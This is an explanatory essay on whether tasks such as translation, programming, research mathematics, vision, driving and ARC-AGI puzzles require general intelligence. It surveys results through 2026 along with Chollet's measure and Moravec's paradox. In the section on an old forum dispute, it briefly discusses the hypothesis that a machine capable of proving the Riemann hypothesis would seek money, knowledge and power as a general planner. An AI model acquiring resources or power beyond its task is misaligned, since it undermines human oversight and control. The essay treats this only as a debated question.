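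The same model passed or failed depending on whether it was given a page of instructions for playing a persona, so the result depended heavily on acting. Judges chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, as the human 23% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, which is far more capable but had no persona, 21% of the time. Judges mostly made small talk, and an expert with unlimited time would be much harder to fool. No narrow program is known to have passed this two-conversation version, so it may still require a broad command of language. But it doesn't require the full range of human abilities, since GPT-4.5 passed without many of them.

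### Programming

Like translation, programming looks AI-complete because a program can be about anything its users do. Programming contests are easier to study than ordinary software work, since each problem has an exact specification and automatic tests. OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training in programming and a hand-designed strategy for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. It placed in the 49th percentile under the contest rules and reached gold-medal level only when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50.

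In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky and colleagues (2025) then gave the same problems to an early version of o3, a later general model. It reached gold level within the normal limit and without the hand-designed strategy. In training, it had learned to write a slow but simple program to check the output of its fast one. This comparison favours the general model, but o3 also had more training than o1, so it doesn't show that breadth made the difference.

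### From the Olympiad to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a cleaner comparison because specialised and general systems attempted it a year apart. In 2024 DeepMind entered two systems built for mathematics. AlphaProof learned the way AlphaZero does, but instead of playing games it proved statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It practised on a large number of problems that a fine-tuned language model had translated from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with a program that deduced the consequences. People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, though some solutions took up to three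 days.

In 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold and sooner than most forecasters had expected. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. Google's model had some specialized preparation, as it had trained on theorem-proving data and received some general hints about Olympiad problems.

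But gold-medal mathematics did not require a general assistant. Aristotle, a specialised system that the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems that summer. 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) reports that later in the year Aristotle proved a version of a number-theory problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and that had been open for almost thirty years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, pointed out that the proof was short and relatively easy, and might have been in the training data.

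Broad models pulled clearly ahead in research mathematics in 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades mathematicians believed that a suitably scaled square grid was essentially the best arrangement, and that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for infinitely many *n*, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or given a procedure for searching through proof strategies. The proof uses deep results from algebraic number theory to answer an elementary question in geometry, and is about 125 pages long according to Nolan's *OpenAI Just Disproved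 an 80-Year Erdős Conjecture*.

Later that year an early version of Astra, which OpenAI called its "next major model", solved ten major open mathematics problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's announcement that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. In September a still stronger internal model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of communicating agents, all running this model. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. The company reported record results on its benchmarks "including mathematics", which suggests that the model was not built for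 mathematics alone.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI published results on hundreds of other problems in October, and that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the same internal model as before. Nearly all of these results were therefore produced without a harness on this scale, which might look like a specialised mathematical machine assembled from general parts.

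### The Riemann hypothesis and two other proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single vertical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an employee who is not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude, the company's general-purpose assistant, to "take a real stab" at proving it. Claude tried 650 ideas, which all failed. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which proposed arguments, ran numerical checks and refereed one another's work. The employee mostly contributed messages such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but by combining two existing lines of research it proved that at least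 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%.

The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks of work with Claude. Here the human contributed much more. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces part of Alpöge's account. Stepanov had proved an analogous statement for function fields, number-like systems built from polynomials, by an argument that depends on how many times a function vanishes at a point. Counting this involves differentiating the function, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation. Alpöge and Claude found new ideas in a simplified setting, and Alpöge steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. They replaced differentiation with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations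 that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum over the primes up to *X*. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

The result is 17 million lines of Lean, which two independent groups checked within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the model as an internal version of Claude.

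Three days later both Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports. This is a counterpart, for calculations with polynomials, of the famous open question of whether P equals NP. It comes down to comparing two formulas for a square table of numbers $a_{ij}$ with *n* rows:

$$\det A=\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i\sigma(i)},\qquad \operatorname{perm} A=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i\sigma(i)}$$

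Each product takes one number from every row and every column, and the sum runs over all the ways of doing this. The *determinant* gives half the products a minus sign, while the *permanent* adds them all. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a table with 13 rows already yields more than six billion products. A shortcut computes the determinant of that table in only a couple of thousand steps, because the minus signs allow most of the work to cancel. The proofs show that no method using additions and multiplications is comparably fast for the permanent, since the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. Anthropic credits its proof to "an internal research Claude model".

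An internal Claude research model also settled the invariant subspace problem in December, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). A linear operator on a finite-dimensional complex space always maps at least one line through zero into itself. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The model constructed an operator that does not. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method, which links larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, takes operators on them that send every vector to zero when applied enough times, and makes small changes to them so that the sequence approaches an operator on the infinite-dimensional space.

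All three results thus came from versions of a broad model. A "research model" could have had extra training in mathematics, so the evidence that the system was general is weaker here than for Erdős's distance problem, where OpenAI explicitly ruled out special training.

### An old dispute about the first machine to do it

Some years before these proofs, participants in an online forum argued about what the first AI capable of a very hard task would be like, using the Riemann hypothesis as an example. One participant reasoned that a sensible person facing a problem far beyond their current means would first gather money, knowledge and other resources. A machine able to prove the hypothesis might well do the same, which would make it a general planner with a reason to seek power.

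Another participant replied that a very intelligent, goal-driven machine would behave like this with almost any task, so this behaviour tells us little about the *first* machine able to do a particular task. He did not expect an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of the time, but he hoped that, relative to humans, it would be much better at science than at taking over the world. He suggested that evolution had shaped human intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics, and that the balance could be different in a machine.

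His expectation has held up well so far. The systems were broad. In the attempts that Anthropic and Alpöge describe, Claude worked on the mathematics directly, while the companies supplied the computers. We can't tell from the proofs how good the same models would be at gaining power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, sees the Riemann proof as a warning sign. In a post quoted by thezvi, he called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and argued that the methods should generalise to anything that can be tested. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A model might then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can check a model's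 proofs during training, but there is no comparable way to check its wedding plans.

### Did these tasks need breadth?

The mathematical results do show a need for breadth within mathematics. The answer to Erdős's question came from a distant branch of the field, and Claude's result in the summer joined two bodies of work that specialists had not combined. Similarly, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. A system that knew only one branch would have missed these connections. But nobody has shown that a model needs knowledge from outside mathematics to do number theory. A model trained on all of mathematics and nothing else might have found the same connections, and it would still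 be narrow compared with a person.

In *Häggström hävdar tio år!*, the mathematical statistician Häggström (2021) describes an AI system that became superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked places. The system apparently never learned what every human player soon notices, that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there for good. Häggström saw no clear argument for why much bigger tasks should require such ordinary understanding.

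This explanation does not fit the whole record. Chess programs needed no broad training, but the most impressive specialised systems outside board games relied on broadly trained models. RoBERTa was trained on a large amount of general text before it was fine-tuned on Winograd schemas, and AlphaProof trained on problems supplied by a language model. The Transformer translators are better evidence that a narrow system is enough, because they learned from paired sentences alone, but those sentences covered many subjects.

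General models succeeded first in research mathematics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the work requires breadth. The leading companies put most of their money and computing power into such models, partly because they can sell one model for many uses. A fair test would train one model on mathematics alone and another on everything, with the same computing budget, and give both the same open problems. If the mathematical model did as well, breadth would have been convenient but not necessary. If it did far worse even with several times the budget, that would support the claim that research mathematics is AI-complete. No one has published such an experiment at the scale of the 2026 models.

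For now, the necessity claim looks false for sentence-level translation and Olympiad mathematics, and remains open for research mathematics. The timing claim was wrong if "general AI" means a machine with the full range of human abilities, because GPT-4.5 and the first gold-medal models lacked that range. Bar-Hillel's reasoning has held up better than his forecast. These tasks draw on a lot of knowledge that nobody could have written down as rules, and the most practical way anyone has found to give a machine that knowledge is to train it on almost everything people have written.

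## Which tasks looked easy and proved hard?

People recognise a cup from any angle without effort but can't explain how. AI researchers often assumed that machines would soon acquire such abilities, and some were wrong by decades. People later came to think that vision and driving required general intelligence, which was also sometimes wrong.

### The Summer Vision Project

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned the work of a group of summer programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By the end of July, their system was supposed to analyse pictures of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces, against a plain background. In August it would move on to busier backgrounds and patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them with a vocabulary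 of known ones.

The programs would measure the light at each point through colour filters, group similar neighbouring points into regions, trace the outline of each region and compare the shapes with written descriptions. The side of a cylinder, for example, has an outline of two straight lines and two curves. This may work for a clean cylinder on a bare table. But a shadow can split the side of a real cup into two regions, a hand can hide half the outline, and cups vary too much for any short description to cover them all.

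Papert's stated aim for the summer was to build "a significant part of a visual system", though people often retell the project as an attempt to solve all of computer vision. Even so, his plan for August was far too optimistic.

Progress became easy to measure in 2010, with an annual contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The program then had five guesses at the category of each new picture. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet, a neural network) and 3.57% in 2015. A trained person gets about 5% wrong, so programs overtook people at this task 49 years after Papert's memo.

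The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, who had practised on the categories and was tested on 1,500 pictures, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A second person got 12.0% of a smaller set wrong. They lost points by forgetting that a category existed and by mixing up some of the 120 kinds of dog. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first score better than 5.1%, but warned that this did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

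The winning networks could label photographs and do little else. At least this part of vision was therefore easier than people who called vision AI-complete had thought, although it was harder than Papert had expected.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

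Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, traced the discovery to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best programs for controlling the arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec estimated that the average computer of about 1990 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

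Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. We don't notice how impressive these abilities are because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people do it rather poorly, though this was hard to notice before there were computers to compare them with.

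Moravec himself underestimated the problem. He expected the first "universal robots", which would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, between 2000 and 2010. He thought they would need computers capable of a billion operations per second. Ordinary computers reached roughly that speed on time, but the robots did not appear.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) revises the evolutionary explanation. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, so genes cannot store most of what a person knows about seeing. Evolution must instead have improved the brain's design and the way it learns. Even for an old skill, it would have done this only if being better at the skill helped animals survive and reproduce.

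Erdil also suggests that if people with the same amount of training differ little in a skill, evolution has probably selected strongly for it and it will be hard to automate. Machines should catch up sooner in skills where people differ a lot, such as mathematical research. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and much of software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this forecast well.

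Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, denies that the paradox is a law. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, and leaving them out makes it seem that what is easy for people is hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly concludes that how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for machines, rather than inversely related.

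Narayanan adds that people used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, but stopped after neural networks made rapid progress around 2012. The main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published his book, so he was describing the machines of his time. Narayanan is less convincing when he calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, since models solved several famous open problems in mathematics later in the year he wrote that. He did acknowledge that machines improve fastest where they get immediate and accurate feedback, and a proof checker provides such feedback.

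### Hubert Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, compared the field to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He wrote that early successes had repeatedly led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that people rely on context and unconscious processes to understand language and recognise objects, and that the programs of the day had nothing comparable.

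Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compare Dreyfus's paper with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. The organisers, who included Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, thought that ten people could make "a significant advance" in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were as close to experts as anyone could be, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no technical background. Yet the proposal was badly wrong and Dreyfus was mostly right, often for the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the organisers had seen computers do mathematics that only very able people could do, and had no reason to suspect that parsing English would be much harder.

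Armstrong and colleagues generously credit Dreyfus with correctly predicting that decent chess programs were still a long way off, but in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. Richard Greenblatt, who wrote most of it at MIT, had also been an adviser on Papert's vision project, where he was supposed to help with tracing outlines. The same laboratory could produce a respectable chess program within about a year while still being decades away from one that could recognise cups. This contrast supports Dreyfus's broader argument that success on small, well-defined problems would not extend to everyday understanding.

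He went too far when he wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that intelligent machines could not be digital computers. Large language models run on digital computers and cope with most of the ambiguities he had in mind. But they learned to do so from examples, while the programs he criticised followed rules that people had written, so his diagnosis of those programs still looks sound.

Armstrong and colleagues studied only five predictions, all chosen because they were famous, and they warn that most predictions by non-experts are wrong. Their study therefore doesn't show that outsiders make better forecasters. They do think that researchers in 1965 should at least have taken seriously the possibility that Dreyfus was right, and watched whether the pattern he described continued.

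### Driving, misjudged in both directions

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers could not take over because nobody could write down the rules. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce a driver's behaviour in a left turn across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to take in so much at once. Their view was reasonable at the time. That March, the best entry in a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert covered less than eight miles of a roughly 140-mile course. But in 2010 Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take over.

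Companies then made the opposite mistake. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* attributes such forecasts partly to experience with products like online advertising, where a mistake does little harm and a good benchmark score is enough. A car that goes seriously wrong once in 10,000 miles will impress anyone who takes a test ride, but it would go seriously wrong about 27,000 times over 271 million miles.

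By June 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven that distance without a person at the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that it operates in 15 US cities. In November the company said it was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

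Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. By its count, that is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of more than 1,000. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, broadly confirms this. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the same researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars did slightly worse than people.

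An earlier version of Waymo's safety page limits its human benchmarks to surface streets, so they are a poor guide to safety on freeways, where the company has had the most trouble. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo stopped the freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet, then 3,871 vehicles, for a software update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, describes the defect as a risk that the cars might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards or fail to recognise a construction zone.

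Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November three cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents.

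Two more recalls followed, each apparently covering all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. One was for closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to the other. It happened in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Then passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. A human driver would know that the order to stop still applied.

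### Is Waymo a narrow success?

Waymo's software can only drive, so it is narrow by any ordinary standard. It is less clear whether it does the same job as a human driver. Its cars keep to roads the company has mapped in advance, a limitation analysts point out in Quartz (2026). Waymo adds territory a district at a time, partly because of regulation. As it expanded within California, it had to seek approval for an updated passenger safety plan, according to a letter from the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026).

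Remote staff can also help self-driving cars that get stuck. Waymo says its staff answer queries from the car while the software continues to drive. Even a little help bears on whether driving requires general intelligence, because the staff may be supplying general understanding in the cases where the software lacks it. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that these helpers should have defined powers, and that regulators should know what they can authorise and how companies log it.

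Every day, Waymo's cars make the kind of left turn that Levy and Murnane doubted could be automated. City driving doesn't require general intelligence if the standard is to drive on mapped streets, with occasional help, and crash less often than people do. No narrow system has yet met the stricter standard of driving alone wherever a licensed driver can.

Whether one ever will depends on how many unusual situations there are and how well engineers can handle each one separately. Waymo had updated its cars to handle police hand signals by November, which suggests this approach can work. But its July update for construction zones did not prevent new incidents within four months. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists further problems with flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut. If such cases keep turning up as fast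 as engineers fix them, a car may need something closer to a person's general knowledge of how the world works.

### Robots in factories and homes

Robots without general intelligence have painted and welded cars for decades. Factories make this possible by bringing each part to the same place in the same orientation. Building a robot for a kitchen is much harder, because things there can be anywhere.

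Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has long complained about forecasts that ignore this difficulty. Brooks (2017) ridiculed a prediction that robots would cut the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He wrote that no robots were doing this work at the time and that nobody had given a realistic demonstration.

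On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions, which he scores every January. He expected a laboratory robot that could navigate almost any American home no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. A "no earlier than" prediction looks correct until the event happens, so a good score in the early years means little. He was too cautious about driverless taxis. He expected a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited part of a major city, no earlier than 2032, but Waymo was offering something very close to that in San Francisco by 2024. In his January 2026 scorecard he remained pessimistic about humanoid robots, and expected the hands of those in practical use to remain far clumsier than human hands beyond 2036.

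Broad training may well matter more for a household robot than for a self-driving taxi, because homes contain far more kinds of objects than roads do and aren't designed to a common standard. Factory work such as packing car parts varies much less, so a robot trained only for that job might do it as well as one with broader training.

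## Can a test be built that only general intelligence passes?

Engineers beat chess, CAPTCHAs and the Winograd schemas by preparing for them. They knew what kind of problem to expect, so they could build in the right method or collect enough examples. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to design a test that nobody could prepare for. It uses small visual puzzles, each with its own rule, and most people can solve them without practice. No AI did well on the test, now called ARC-AGI, for about five years, and its designers have since added two harder versions. The best models now score above 90% on the first two versions. On the third, leading models score between 50% and 100%, depending largely on how much they can remember between moves.

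### How developers buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. His extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the move stored with it. With enough stored situations it will play superbly, though it has learned almost nothing that would help with a different game.

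People have to learn chess, so Chollet thinks we can safely infer that a strong human player is good at learning in general. The brilliant but otherwise unexceptional chess players whom Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention suggest that this inference is shaky even for people. It fails completely for a machine whose builders supplied the skill. Chollet therefore rejects the usual account of the AI effect, in which critics unfairly change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. He thinks the critics had a point, because the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who wrote it.

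Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. If he is right, almost every claim that success at a single job would be evidence of general intelligence is mistaken. Claims that a job requires general intelligence are also in doubt, though acquiring the skill without it may be impractical. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million recorded situations were not enough to teach a neural network to drive. He also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want the task done, which matters for his later argument about automation.

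### Intelligence as a rate of learning

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified notation:

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,v_T\cdot\frac{G_T}{P_T+E_T}\right]$$

The average covers all the tasks *T* in a chosen range, and $v_T$ is the value we place on reaching a set level of skill at each. $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and $E_T$ is the relevant new information it receives in training. $G_T$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a good solution, from 0 to 1, that the system still has to work out, given its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet's full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through.

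Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill at a task for which *v* is 1 and *G* is 0.5, and both start with *P* = 0.2. One needs *E* = 0.2 and scores 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The other needs *E* = 0.8 and scores 0.5/1, or 0.5. Although they are equally skilled, the first is two and a half times as intelligent, at least on this one task. If the training examples already cover everything in the test, *G* is zero, and the system scores zero however well it performs.

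Chollet measures all these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs, and no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. He accepts that his formula, like Majumdar's, also depends on the choice of tasks. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he considers human intelligence highly specialised, and he proposes to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people. His puzzles are supposed to keep *P* and *E* small by relying on very little knowledge and giving only a few examples of each rule, but they don't measure either quantity directly.

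### The first version

ARC-AGI-1 contains 1,000 puzzles, with 400 for practice, 400 for public evaluation and 200 for a hidden test. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answer must be exactly right, including its height and width, and Chollet originally allowed three tries. The rules draw only on what he believes people know from birth, such as that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry.

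One puzzle in Chollet's paper depends on counting. In a simplified version, the first grid contains three blue crosses and one red square, and the answer is a small grid with one blue cross. The rule could be to copy the blue shape, the cross, or whichever shape appears most often. The second example has two blue crosses and four red squares, and the answer is one red square, so only the last rule fits both. The test grid contains five green L-shapes and three blue crosses, so the answer is one green L in a grid just big enough to hold it. A program that had only stored the earlier answers couldn't copy one of them to solve the test, because neither contains a green L.

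Early language models scored poorly, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at about 5% in 2024. In June 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest called ARC Prize, which a foundation of the same name now runs. The best score in the contest rose from 33% to 55.5% in its first year, according to ARC Prize (2024). On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had made a breakthrough, solving 75.7% of a set of unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

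A correct grid may be weak evidence that the solver has learned a rule. *PotARCin* (2026) treats the rule as the skill in Chollet's definition and examines whether a solver can reuse it on closely related problems.

### The second version

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format but often combine several rules or use a rule that changes with the context. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study in which human volunteers with no training collectively solved every puzzle. The average participant got about 60% right, while the released version of o3 got about 3%.

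A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The team had trained its system on large numbers of artificially generated puzzles. Chollet had written in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which developers can produce new examples at will, but developers were able to do this with puzzles in his own format.

Commercial models, which had far more computing power available, were already ahead. In December, ARC Prize (2025) scored the best of them at 37.6%, and a system that made a model repeatedly improve its own answers at 54%. Later that month, Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles by building its own software around GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90%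 on both versions at a negligible cost per puzzle.

The contest entries caught up within months. In results announced on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Contest rules limit computing to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*).

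### A specialist with 75 million parameters

The best evidence that ARC-AGI doesn't require broad intelligence comes from a very small network, because the big commercial models are themselves broad. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Leading language models have thousands of times as many. Its builders trained the small model from scratch, using only ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with two tries at each. In 2024, researchers at New York University tested people on the same 400 puzzles, and they averaged 64% with three tries.

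The builders fitted the model closely to the format of the test. They gave it the position of each cell in two dimensions, whereas a language model would read the grid as one long string. They multiplied the training data by making altered copies of the puzzles, had the network predict several cells at once, and ranked its candidate answers before choosing. Training the model and producing all the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The project began as an attempt to train a scoring function for an evolutionary search. This didn't work well, but the supporting model that generated candidate answers turned out to be good at the puzzles.

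The model is as narrow as a chess program and can't hold a conversation or recognise a cup. Yet it does as well as an average person on these puzzles, so doing that well doesn't require a general system. A score of 76% is well below the best models' 97.5%, and developers have been able to study the public evaluation puzzles since 2019. On ARC-AGI-2, the same design solved only about 17%, or 22% when eight copies worked together.

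Other small systems follow a similar pattern. ARC Prize lists a 7-million-parameter network that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The harder version was a better filter, but probably only for a while. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, a higher percentage than the previous year's winner scored on the hidden puzzles.

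Such a model rates higher under Chollet's definition than one might expect, because it reached its skill with little built-in knowledge and little data, but its range of tasks is tiny. Chollet treats range and efficiency as separate parts of intelligence, and the percentage of puzzles solved measures neither.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People given no instructions solved every game.

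A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the standard for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. For each level:

$$\text{score}=\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human's actions}}{\text{AI's actions}}\right)^{2}\right\}$$

If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to do well by trying everything. Thinking time doesn't count, and later levels carry more weight. An ordinary player would also score well below 100%. Someone who needs 15 actions where the second-best player needed 10 would score 44%.

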